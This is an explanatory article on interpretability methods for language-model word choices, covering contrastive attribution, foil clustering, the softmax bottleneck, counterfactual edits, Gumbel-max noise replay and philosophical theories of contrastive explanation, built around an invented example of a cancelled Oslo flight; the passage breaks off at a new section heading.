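Tokens with similar scores may have nothing else in common. We can also group tokens if the same input words separate them from the chosen token. The table shows invented contrastive erasure scores for the Oslo sentence, with " cancelled" as the target.

| Foil | Score for "closed" | Score for "flight" |
|---|---|---|
| " delayed" | 0.77 | 0.02 |
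| " postponed" | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| " canceled" | 0.01 | 0.01 |

" postponed" has a probability of at most 0.02, so it isn't a close alternative. But it belongs in the same group as " delayed", because "closed" favours " cancelled" over each by about the same amount.

### Clusters of foils in GPT-2

Yin and Neubig grouped tokens this way on a large scale:

1. Choose a target from the ten most frequent words in a part of speech, and 500 sentences from a collection of Wikipedia articles.
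2. In each sentence, compute a contrastive attribution for the target against each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens.
3. Join each foil's attributions for all the sentences into one long vector.
4. Cluster the vectors with k-means, which divides them into a set number of groups so that each vector is near its group's average.

With eight parts of speech and two gradient methods, this comes to 800 million attributions. Yin and Neubig left out erasure because it would have taken too much computation.

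The table compares some of the clusters with the nearest neighbours of each cluster's most frequent foil in GPT-2's embedding space.

| Target | Some foils in the cluster | Some nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| "he" | "she", "her", "herself", "hers" | "she", "he", "they", "we" |
| "man" | "fruit", "ship", "glass", "rock" | "meat", "vegetables", "apple" |
| "page" | "tabs", "icons", "doors", "teeth" | "tab", "apps", "browser" |
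| "five" | "the", "to", "a", "in" | "the", "a", "an", "it" |

The neighbours of "fruit" are mostly about food, but its cluster contains inanimate nouns on many subjects, which the same evidence can rule out. For example, in "Kelly Pool was neither invented by a", the verb "invented" indicates that the next noun should be a person. The cluster for "page" contains plural nouns, which don't fit after "a". The word "black" has one cluster of colours and another of nationalities and places. In a sentence about general relativity, the word "relativity" helped separate "black" from the other colours.

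Other clusters make little sense. The one for "five" looks almost the same as one for "back", and both consist mainly of very common words and punctuation. Yin and Neubig list only the 20 most frequent foils in each cluster, so any large, mixed cluster would look like this. Even the cluster of inanimate nouns includes "mouse" and "fish". K-means always returns groups, even when the data contain none, and Yin and Neubig judged the results mainly by reading them.

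The target also matters less than the procedure suggests. For gradient × input, a contrastive score is the target's score minus the foil's. If s(a) is the list of scores for token a, the difference between the vectors for foils f and g is

[s(t) − s(f)] − [s(t) − s(g)] = s(g) − s(f).

The target t cancels, so it affects the distance between two foils only through the choice of sentences, unless the scores are rescaled. Two foils are close together when little in those sentences separates them. This may be why "five" and "back" have such similar clusters.

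### Words the model often confuses

To find pairs of words that GPT-2 often confuses, Yin and Neubig used a confusion score. At every position where word a is correct, they recorded the probability the model gave to word b, then added up these probabilities and divided by N, the number of sentences:

confusion(a → b) = (1/N) Σ p(b), over the positions where a is correct.

They calculated the same figure in the other direction and kept the smaller of the two. Suppose a collection has 1,000 sentences. The token " cancelled" is correct 20 times, and the model gives " delayed" an average probability of 0.25 in those places, so the confusion is 20 × 0.25 / 1,000 = 0.005. The token " delayed" is correct 50 times, and the model gives " cancelled" an average of 0.04, so the confusion in that direction is 50 × 0.04 / 1,000 = 0.002. The pair's score is the smaller figure, 0.002. Taking the smaller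 figure excludes pairs where the model confuses the words in only one direction.

Among the pairs in the user study, "wine" and "grape" scored highest, at 0.0106. "Son" and "brother" scored 0.0027, and "summer" and "winter" scored 0.0003. The scores depend on how often the words appear, so the low score for "summer" and "winter" doesn't mean that GPT-2 rarely splits probability between them. Dividing by the number of times a is correct would make pairs easier to compare. The score also averages over contexts, so it can't distinguish a model that always gives " delayed" a probability of 0.25 from one that gives it a probability of 1 in a quarter of contexts and 0 in the rest.

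In the user study, the students did worst on the pairs "son" and "brother", "fast" and "super", and "black" and "green". For every type of explanation, they made most of their errors on sentences where no input word made one of the two options more likely, so an attribution had little evidence to highlight.

### Two ways to tie

The logit gap between two tokens is the dot product of the hidden state (the model's vector for the context) and the difference between the tokens' output vectors. The gap can be small because this context gives little evidence for one token over the other, or because the output vectors are so similar that the gap would be small in almost any context.

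Suppose hidden states and output vectors have only two numbers each and the constants are zero. " cancelled" has the output vector (2, 1), " delayed" has (2, −1) and " canceled" has (1.9, 0.9). Subtracting the other two vectors from that of " cancelled" gives (0, 2) for " delayed" and (0.1, 0.1) for " canceled".

| Text before "the flight to Oslo was" | Hidden state | Gap to " delayed" | Gap to " canceled" |
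|---|---|---|---|
| "Fog closed the runway, and" | (2.165, 0.035) | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| "The airline went bankrupt, and" | (2.2, 1.5) | 3.00 | 0.37 |
| "The crew arrived an hour late, and" | (2.2, −1.5) | −3.00 | 0.07 |

In the fog sentence, " delayed" scores close to " cancelled" because the second number in the state is almost zero. A different context easily separates them. The two spellings stay close in all three contexts because their output vectors are nearly the same. An investigator can't distinguish these cases using the fog sentence's scores alone, but can do so by measuring both gaps in many contexts and comparing how much they vary.

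*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) notes that similar words tend to get similar output vectors. But two spellings of a word can't have identical vectors if the model is to keep to British or American usage. The vectors must differ in some direction, so that British-looking text can shift the hidden state along it to favour " cancelled". Shifts like this can also change the scores of whole groups of tokens. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that gender can correspond to a direction in the hidden state, which would help explain why the female pronouns clustered together.

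The geometry also explains why foil clusters can differ from embedding neighbours. Ordinary distance depends on every difference between two output vectors, while the gradient × input distance between foils depends only on differences in directions where the input words affect the state. "Fruit" and "ship" differ in many ways, but most of those differences may not matter in sentences where the next word is "man".

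### The softmax bottleneck

A hidden state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. In one experiment described below, the state had 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary had 49,152 tokens. The model can't set that many logits independently, so some gaps between logits depend on others. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) describes it using a table of the true log probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. If the rank is more than d + 1, a model whose hidden state has d numbers must get some of the probabilities wrong.

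*Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) gives an example in which a jester can't decide whether to bow first to a king or a woman, and the text stops just before naming the choice. Ideally, "king" and "woman" would each get a probability of 0.4. GPT-2 gave "woman" 0.5, "queen" 0.2 and "man" 0.1.

The output vectors of the four words tend to form a parallelogram, so that "king" differs from "man" in the same way as "queen" differs from "woman". *HistAlign* (2023) explains that a hidden state close to "king" and "woman" is then also close to "man" and "queen". If the parallelogram is exact and the constants are zero, then in every context

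z(king) + z(woman) = z(man) + z(queen),

and therefore

p(king) × p(woman) = p(man) × p(queen).

If "king" and "woman" have equal probabilities, neither can exceed 0.25, because the combined probability of "man" and "queen" must be at least as high as that of "king" and "woman". With GPT-2's figures, the formula gives "king" a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.04, which fits its absence from the top three.

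A close alternative may therefore score well mainly because of its position among the other output vectors. An analyst could search the jester's sentence for evidence of a queen and find none. If a foil seems out of place, it is worth checking whether its output vector is close to a combination of the other leading tokens' vectors.

It is less clear how often this happens in larger models. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that a state with two numbers is enough to give the top token the right probability, whatever the vocabulary size. The proof doesn't cover cases like "king" and "woman", where two tokens should share the lead, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable vectors. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calculated how well an output layer of rank 2,560 could match real next-token frequencies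 if nothing else limited the model. The fit was good, but the actual model with a state of that size fell short of it. The limit on rank therefore doesn't seem to explain most of that model's errors.

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer also slows learning, because it compresses the training signal on its way back to the earlier layers. They measured a loss of 95% to 99% of the signal's size in several model families. They then trained models with the same 2-billion-parameter design but output layers of different ranks. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to match the rank-32 model's performance after about 11 billion. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as a partial limit on what models can express in practice.

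### Sampling that allows for the bottleneck

In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues use the output vectors to decide which tokens to trust. If a model has minimized its training loss, the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, equals the average weighted by the true probabilities. Many distributions can have this same average. If one of them gives a token zero probability, the token's score may come from the bottleneck. The method rejects such tokens, but it uses only distributions in which no token's probability exceeds the model's by more than a set factor.

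The paper's toy example has three tokens with one-number output vectors of 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. The model gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and the factor is set to 1.9. The distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) stays within this limit and has almost the same average, about 0.585, so the method rejects the first token. No permitted distribution gives either of the other tokens zero probability, so it keeps both. It therefore keeps a token with a probability of 0.17 and rejects one with 0.33, which no minimum-probability cutoff could do.

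When Finlayson and colleagues restricted sampling to nearly greedy choice, their method produced more human-like text than a matched threshold rule in all four sizes of GPT-2. For the smallest model, the similarity score rose from 85.0 to 87.8. With less restrictive settings, neither approach was consistently better. People preferred the new method by 43% to 38% in one comparison and by 48% to 47% in another. Using more of the information in the output vectors improved the results, which supports the idea that the bottleneck causes some of GPT-2's errors. The method takes about 0.1 seconds per token on average, even with an approximation that uses a much smaller matrix.

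### Computations that promote a whole class of words

Output vectors show which tokens a hidden state can favour together, but not how the model produced that state. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognizable concept. Its attribution graphs show which features were active for a prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the output. Some features promote a particular token and others a class of tokens.

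*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, one path led from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and another led from "capital" to features that promoted the names of capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, it named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features that promoted capitals, it gave answers that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones produced "Sacramento".

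"Austin" and "Sacramento" therefore share the support for capitals, and the features for the state separate them. In another example, before the model began a line to rhyme with "grab it", features for rhyming sounds had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit", so the two candidates had a common cause several words before either could appear.

This is stronger evidence of shared reasons than a cluster of attributions, because the researchers changed the features and observed the expected effects. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they grouped related features by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate this grouping. Like ALTI-Logit, attribution graphs treat attention weights as fixed, so they can't explain where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues'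 largest replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only half of a set of test cases. They add correction terms for individual prompts to make the outputs match exactly, but the replacement can still compute those outputs differently.

### Comparing how a model predicts groups of tokens

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) look for computation that two models share without first identifying what it does. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then test whether a model's internal vectors are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is 1 if they are equally similar to both, and 0 if the model's own variants are always closer. On a simple task with six known algorithms, the score was high for pairs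 of models that used the same algorithm and low for other pairs.

Sun and Toneva used this score to compare how GPT-2 predicts different groups of tokens with how it identifies parts of speech. The score averaged 0.48 across all tokens in 100 web sentences. Articles and prepositions were no different from this average, but closing brackets, closing quotation marks and sentence-ending punctuation scored higher, which suggests that GPT-2 relies more on grammar to predict them. But Sun and Toneva chose the groups themselves, and they compared positions where different tokens came next, not alternatives at the same position. Their result can suggest that GPT-2 predicts full stops and question marks in similar ways, but it can't explain why the model chose one over the other.

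### Subtracting one context from another

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) holds the output vectors fixed and subtracts one hidden state from another. Multiplying the difference by every output vector shows which tokens one context favours more than the other. In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, subtracting the state for "The cold dog was" from the one for "The hot dog was" gave tokens such as "tast", "delicious" and "flavor". Subtracting in the other direction gave "grooming", "Paw" and "Bark".

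Two contexts can therefore separate a whole group of tokens at once, but the group may depend on more than one property. Tuomi moved the cold-dog state towards the hot-dog state along a direction for edible things, which raised food's share of the combined food and animal probability from 0 to only 0.03. Moving it along a direction away from pets raised the share to 0.01, and moving it along both directions raised it to 0.98, far more than the sum of their separate effects.

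The tokens at the top of such a list can also be misleading. Tuomi compared five copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random starting weights, using four contrasts such as hot against cold. The copies' top-ten lists overlapped by 0.08 on average, where 1 means identical lists. But in all 20 combinations of copy and contrast, the difference between the states favoured words chosen to represent the correct side of the contrast. The published examples are the most illustrative of several hundred, so they don't show how often the method gives a readable result.

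For the Oslo sentence, an investigator could subtract the state for "Fog covered the runway" from the state for "Fog closed the runway", keeping the rest of the sentence the same. If both spellings of "cancelled" rise by similar amounts relative to " delayed" and " postponed", then "closed" separates the claim of cancellation from the claim of delay. The investigator should choose these four words in advance, because the words at the top of the list may be specific to that model.

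## Finding what would have changed the choice

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led the model to write a different word. An investigator can look for such a change by editing the input until a chosen alternative scores higher than the word the model wrote. They can also reuse the random draw that picked the word and see what it would have produced with a different prompt or model.

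### Small edits that change a prediction

In the Oslo example, erasing "closed" put " delayed" ahead but left a broken sentence. "Fog slowed traffic on the runway" would be a more natural edit. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, introduced MiCE, a method that searches for small, fluent edits. They designed it for classifiers, which sort texts into categories. MiCE trains a second model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text:

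1. Use gradient norms to find the tokens that most affect the classifier's score for the text's category.
2. Mask between 20% and 55% of the tokens, starting with the most influential.
3. Put the category's name in front of the text and train the editor to restore the missing words.

The editor learns to fill gaps with words that suit the named category. To explain a prediction, MiCE then names the foil:

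1. Put the foil category's name in front of the original text, mask the most influential tokens and have the editor write 15 versions.
2. Repeat with other masked shares up to 55%, using binary search to find a small share that still changes the prediction.
3. If no version produces the foil, keep the three that come closest and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

| Task | Predictions changed to the foil | Average share of words changed |
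|---|---|---|
| film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17.3% |
| newsgroup posts, six topics | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| reading comprehension, multiple choice | 91.5% | 33.1% |

Masking random tokens instead raised the share for film reviews to 25.7%. These edits are small only relative to the length of the review, since 17.3% of a 230-word review is 40 words. The search may also miss smaller edits.

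In one reading exercise, a letter says the writer will meet Ann "at the train station", and the classifier answered that Ann would travel by train. MiCE changed the phrase to "at your home on foot", and the answer became "on foot". The edit suggests the station mattered, but it also added the foil to the text. In the Oslo example, an editor could get the model to choose " delayed" by mentioning other delayed flights, but we would learn little about how the model handled fog. For word choices, it seems sensible to forbid edits that contain the target or the foil.

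### Keeping only what separates two options

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, change the model's internal vector instead of the text. If h is the hidden state and d is the target's output vector minus the foil's, they replace h with its projection onto d:

C(h) = d (d · h) / (d · d).

This removes everything at right angles to d, which adds equally to both logits. In the earlier two-number version of the Oslo step, h is (2.165, 0.035) and d is (0, 2), so C(h) is (0, 0.035). The gap between " cancelled" and " delayed" is still 0.07, but the first number, which added 4.33 to both logits, is now 0.

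To measure a feature's effect, Jacovi and colleagues remove it and compare the target's share of the pair's probability before and after:

δ = p(t)/[p(t) + p(f)] − q(t)/[q(t) + q(f)],

where p and q are the probabilities before and after the change, t is the target and f is the foil. Removing "closed" gives 0.52 − 0.33 = 0.19. Because the projection preserves the gap, an investigator can also calculate this share without it.

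The researchers took a natural language inference model and removed the information that all the content words of the second sentence also appeared in the first. This lowered the share of "entailment" by 0.433 against "neutral" but by only 0.006 against "contradiction". A small effect doesn't prove that the model didn't use the feature, since an earlier layer may already have used it. The method also doesn't produce an edited sentence, so it doesn't show a user what to write differently.

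### Edits for models that write text

MiCE needs a fixed set of categories, which free text doesn't have. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) solves this by treating the language model and a classifier of its output as one system, and searching for prompt changes that alter the classifier's result. For the Oslo text, the classifier could label the flight as cancelled or delayed, so both spellings would count as the same outcome. Because sampling varies the output, an investigator should compare many outputs from each prompt.

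*iFlip* (2026) prompts a large language model to make the edits. After the first attempt, it gives the model the classifier's new prediction and confidence, then prompts it for a smaller edit that keeps the new prediction. Other versions of the method give the model attribution scores or written comments.

Models can also edit their own inputs. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) asks a model to change a text so that the model's answer changes. According to Beckers's summary in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), models still do this rather poorly. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the edits were smaller but less faithful when the model was first asked to identify the evidence for its answer.

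### When almost any edit works

Unrelated edits, like removing random words, can easily reverse a tiny gap. Suppose unrelated edits to the Oslo prompt, such as replacing "Oslo" with "Bergen", shift each gap by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2.

| Comparison | Gap | Unrelated edits that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| " cancelled" over " delayed" | 0.07 | 36% |
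| " cancelled" over " canceled" | 0.22 | 14% |
| both spellings over " delayed" | 0.66 | 0.05% |
| " cancelled" over " already" | 1.10 | almost none |

If someone tries 15 independent, unrelated edits, the chance that at least one puts " delayed" ahead of " cancelled" is over 99%. A search like MiCE's tries at least that many and stops at the first success, so it will almost always find an edit, even if that edit has nothing to do with the reason for the choice.

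An investigator should therefore report how many unrelated edits also reverse the order, using fluent edits that change about as many words as the one being tested. As with removing words, the size of the shift matters too. If "Fog slowed traffic on the runway" moves the gap from 0.07 to −0.90, the shift is almost five times the standard deviation of the shifts from unrelated edits. A move to −0.05 would be well within their usual range.

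When a model samples its output, editing the prompt changes the word probabilities but doesn't guarantee a particular word. Beckers proposes a stricter criterion, still untested, for when a different output counts as a good counterfactual explanation. The output must differ substantially from the original relative to the size of the edit, and it must be at least as probable after the edit as the original was before it. For the Oslo step, " delayed" would need a probability of at least 0.30 under the edited prompt.

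### Replaying the random draw

Sampling the edited prompt again changes both the prompt and the random draw. To keep the draw, an investigator can use the Gumbel-max method, which gives every token its own random number:

1. For each token, draw a number r between 0 and 1 and calculate its noise value, g = −ln(−ln r). These values follow the Gumbel distribution.
2. Add each token's noise to its log probability.
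3. Choose the token with the highest total.

This gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The chance that token a has the highest total is

∫ p(a) e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x) Σ p(v)) dx,

where x is the winning total and runs over all real numbers. The probabilities sum to 1, so substituting s = e^(−x) turns this into p(a) ∫ e^(−s) ds, with s running from 0 to infinity, which equals p(a).

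Ignoring the minor tokens, suppose the four named tokens in the Oslo example get noise values of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose also that an earlier sentence in British spelling had raised " cancelled" to 0.50 and lowered " canceled" to 0.04.

| Token | Noise | Log probability | Total | Log probability after British text | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cancelled" | 0.2 | −1.20 | −1.00 | −0.69 | −0.49 |
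| " delayed" | 0.1 | −1.27 | −1.17 | −1.27 | −1.17 |
| " canceled" | 0.5 | −1.43 | −0.93 | −3.22 | −2.72 |
| " already" | 0.3 | −2.30 | −2.00 | −2.30 | −2.00 |

In this run, the model writes " canceled", although " cancelled" is more probable. With the British text and the same noise, it would have written " cancelled". It would also have written " cancelled" without the British text if the noise for " canceled" had been below 0.42.

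### Experiments with replayed noise

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues applied this method to whole texts in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024). They saved the state of the random number generator at each token, which let them recreate the noise without storing a value for every word in the vocabulary.

In one test, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra that ended sadly. When the researchers renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and replayed the noise, the second sentence stayed the same, but the story ended happily. With new noise, the text changed after a few words. Deleting "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words of the story. An apparently irrelevant edit can therefore affect a distant word choice. In 4,000 tests on answers to user prompts, replaying the noise kept the text closer to the original than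 new noise did.

Chatzi and colleagues also had the model invent census records for 114 people. The median income was the same for men and women. When the researchers changed a person's sex and reran the model with the same random noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The average change doesn't depend on the sampling method, because every valid method gives the same probabilities after the edit, but the number of people whose income stayed the same does depend on it.

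For existing text, the noise is usually unknown. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer it from the words. At each position, they draw a total (log probability plus noise) for the word that appeared and lower totals for all the others, then subtract the log probabilities to get the noise. Many noise values could have produced the same word, so this gives a range of possible counterfactuals.

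They also used the method to study edits to the model. One edit was supposed to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. When they replayed the noise for 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, only 54.6% of the new versions put it in Rome, and other details often changed too. Even on unrelated openings from Wikipedia, the edited model's text differed from the original by about 10% to 15%, measured by edit distance.

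*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses recovered noise to help a model improve a student's essay while keeping it similar to the original. The method multiplies the noise by a number β, and a higher β keeps the text closer to the student's wording. On one set of student summaries, its revisions matched the requested scores better than those of the other methods tested (agreement of 0.668, against 0.327 for the next best), though one other method stayed closer to the originals. Multiplying the noise by β has the same effect on the probabilities as setting the temperature to β, so explaining a word sampled at temperature 1 requires keeping β at 1.

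### Other noise models give other answers

The main objection to these counterfactuals is that different sampling methods can give the same probabilities but different answers about what would have happened. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019), which introduced Gumbel-max counterfactuals to study medical decisions, points out that data can't show which answer is right.

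The usual decoder uses one random number to pick a segment, so its counterfactuals depend on the order of the vocabulary. The table shows what would have replaced " canceled" after the British text, averaged over all the draws that could have produced " canceled". In the remaining cases, the replacement is " already" or one of the minor tokens.

| Sampling method | " cancelled" | " delayed" | still " canceled" |
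|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise, replayed | 51% | 19% | 17% |
| one number, replayed, in the order " cancelled", " delayed", " canceled" | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| one number, replayed, in the order " cancelled", " canceled", " delayed" | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| a new draw | 50% | 28% | 4% |

With the first vocabulary order, the British text would usually have changed " canceled" to " delayed", just because their segments are next to each other. With the other order, it would usually have changed only the spelling, even though the language model and its probabilities are the same.

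Oberst and Sontag respond by requiring counterfactual stability. A change may replace word a with word b only if it multiplies b's probability by a larger factor than a's. Equivalently, b's logit must rise relative to a's. Gumbel noise always satisfies this condition. If a was chosen originally, the sum of its logit and noise was higher than b's total. With the same noise, b can overtake a only if b's logit rises relative to a's.

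Stability forbids a switch from an outcome whose probability stayed the same to one whose probability fell. Replaying a single random number can cause such a switch. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, the first outcome stays at 0.25 and the second falls from 0.30 to 0.25, yet the result can change from the first to the second. Chatzi and colleagues warn that Gumbel-max sampling is no longer guaranteed to be stable when combined with top-k or top-p.

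But stability doesn't determine the outcome in the Oslo case, because all three replayed results in the table satisfy it. It does imply that " canceled" would have stayed 17% of the time, since no other word may switch to " canceled". The chance of " cancelled" could still be anywhere from 0% to 83%.

Ravfogel and colleagues give another argument for Gumbel noise. If a sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities when there are more than two tokens. This justifies using Gumbel noise in samplers of that type, but it doesn't show that a real decoder works that way.

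Beckers argues that the general answer should be to rerun the model on the new prompt with a new draw. This requires no assumption about the noise and works with any commercial model. He regards stability as a bias toward the original output, which suits some purposes but not explanation, because it makes it harder to find changes that would have produced a different output. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also notes that Gumbel counterfactuals always make the observed token more likely. In the Oslo example, they raise the chance of " canceled" from 4% to 17%.

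For applications that need stability, Beckers suggests drawing again without the words that would violate it. This avoids choosing a noise model, but the results no longer average out to the model's probabilities. If we apply it to every word that could have appeared at the Oslo step, " cancelled" gets about 75% on average after the British text, although the model gives it 50%.

An investigator can tell whether British spelling makes " cancelled" more likely by comparing its probabilities, 0.30 and 0.50, without a noise model. Finding out what one particular run would have written requires the decoder's sampling method and its saved random state. Without them, the investigator can give only a range for the probability that the run would have written " cancelled", even assuming stability.

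## When a group of close alternatives counts as an explanation

At the Oslo step, " cancelled", " delayed" and " canceled" together have 82% of the probability. Whether that explains why the model wrote " cancelled" depends on what an explanation has to do. Philosophers of science were debating that question long before language models existed.

### What a why-question asks for

In *Pragmatics of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) describes an explanation as an answer to a why-question. In his theory, the question comes with a contrast class, a set of possibilities that includes the one that happened, and the answer has to favour that one over the others. People often leave the set unstated. *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) discusses the claim that Adam ate the apple because he was hungry. This may be true if the alternative was giving the apple back to Eve, and false if it was eating a pear.

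A list of close alternatives comes from the model's scores, so it may not be the contrast class that the person asking has in mind. Someone who asks why the text contains " cancelled" may be wondering why the flight didn't leave on time, and none of the close alternatives means that the flight left on time.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton requires the answer to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. His example is why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones didn't have syphilis too, although it is a cause of Smith's paresis either way. Contrastive attribution follows the same idea when it gives "flight" almost no credit for " cancelled" over " delayed".

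In *Causal Explanation* (1986), Lewis requires an explanation to cite a cause of the fact that wouldn't have been a cause of the foil. For example, he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains doesn't explain the choice, because it would also have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. Lipton objects that this condition is too easy to meet. If Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still meet it but would no longer explain his choice. The same problem can arise with a prompt. Suppose the Oslo text began by mentioning three cancelled flights and three delayed ones. The mentions of cancelled flights might be a cause of " cancelled" and not of " delayed", but they wouldn't explain the choice if the mentions of delayed flights favored " delayed" just as strongly.

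Lipton's condition works best with two real cases, such as Smith and Jones. He admits that it is unclear how to apply it when there is only one, as when we ask why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. A word choice is similar, because only one token fills the position. Jacovi and colleagues use a distinction from the computer scientist Tim Miller that helps here. The contrast can be a foil, made by altering the original situation, or a surrogate, which occurred naturally in another.

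A structural causal model can represent both kinds of contrast. It has a variable for each factor and an equation that calculates each variable from its causes. At the Oslo step, the text and the weights determine the scores, and the scores and the random number determine the token. A contrastive answer gives a variable's actual value and a value that would have produced the foil. Under sampling, one answer is that the random number was 0.29 rather than 0.31. Under greedy choice, the answer may be that the text contained "closed" rather than "slowed traffic on".

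Lipton describes an ideal experiment that would compare a case with itself in a possible world where the effect didn't occur. Nobody can do this with Smith, but an investigator can come close with a language model by running it again with one thing changed.

### Why one outcome and not the other

Lewis thinks we can explain why a chance event happened, but never why it happened rather than its alternative. The history before a truly random draw is the same whichever outcome follows, so nothing in it explains the difference. He thinks this holds however unequal the probabilities are. If the Oslo draw were truly random, the prompt could help explain why the model wrote " cancelled", but not why it wrote " cancelled" rather than " already", even though " cancelled" was three times as likely.

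*The Explanation of Chance Events* adds that if the probability of a chance event was already fixed at some earlier time, the event in one sense happens for no reason, even when it has a good explanation. This applies at the Oslo step, where softmax gives " cancelled" a probability of 0.30 before the decoder draws a number.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, rejects Lewis's kind of position as an "untenable compromise". If chance events can have explanations at all, he argues, we can also explain why one happened rather than another. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, quotes Hitchcock's test. It assumes that either the fact E or the foil A occurred, and checks whether some piece of information X changes the probability of E. Leaving out the background assumptions,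 X is relevant to the contrast if

P(E | X, and E or A) ≠ P(E | E or A).

At the Oslo step, " cancelled" has 52% of the probability it shares with " delayed" when the sentence includes "closed", and 33% when it doesn't. "Closed" is therefore relevant, even though a random draw chose the word. Jacovi and colleagues compare this same share before and after removing a feature, so their measure fits Hitchcock's account well. Lewis could reply that "closed" explains why " cancelled" was more probable, but not why it was chosen.

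Sober thinks Hitchcock's test is too weak. If X changes the probability of E, it also changes the probability of A by the same amount in the other direction, so X can pass the test while favouring the outcome that didn't happen. When the evidence at the Oslo step is balanced, "Fog" favours " delayed", but it still counts as relevant to why the model wrote " cancelled".

Under Sober's own rule, the causes must make the fact more probable than the foil, so a coin's fairness can't explain why it landed heads rather than tails. He also suggests measuring explanatory power by subtracting the foil's probability from the fact's, but warns that a single number may not capture it. The table applies this to the Oslo step.

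| What the text says | Foil | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| " cancelled" | " already" | 0.20 |
| " cancelled" | " canceled" | 0.06 |
| " cancelled" | " delayed" | 0.02 |
| " canceled" | " delayed" | −0.04 |
| "cancelled" in either spelling | " delayed" | 0.26 |

If the decoder had drawn " canceled", Sober's rule would not let us explain why it wrote that token rather than " delayed". But it would let us explain why the text says the flight was cancelled rather than delayed, because the two spellings of "cancelled" together are almost twice as likely as " delayed". Grouping tokens by meaning can therefore allow an explanation when the single token has none.

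### What the seed explains

Lewis's argument is about outcomes that nothing determines, but the seed and the scores together usually determine which token a decoder draws. Hicks and Wilson (2021), in *How chance explains*, argue that chances that come from describing a deterministic process in less detail support only a partial explanation, while the detailed process provides a full one. By that standard, the random number completes the explanation at the Oslo step. The decoder wrote " cancelled" because the number was 0.29, which falls in the segment from 0 to 0.30, and the segment for " delayed" starts at 0.30. Even Lewis could accept this as an answer to the contrastive question, because the number would have been different if the decoder had written " delayed".

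The answer is correct, but it has nothing to do with the flight. With the same seed, the random number at that step would also have been 0.29 in a text about cooking.

Most readers want a reason from the text, meaning something in it that raised the target's score relative to the foil's. Some parts of the text can affect the word choice without being reasons in this sense. For example, some text watermarks use a key and the few preceding words in place of the random number generator. If "Oslo" is one of those words, replacing it with "Bergen" could change " cancelled" to " delayed" even if every score stayed the same.

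The random number also explains only one run. In 1,000 runs, the model would write " cancelled" about 300 times and " delayed" about 280 times. Explaining each result separately takes 1,000 random numbers, while the probabilities explain the overall pattern. Sober makes the same point about drawing balls from an urn. He counts both detail and unifying many cases as virtues of an explanation.

### Whether the group only describes the output

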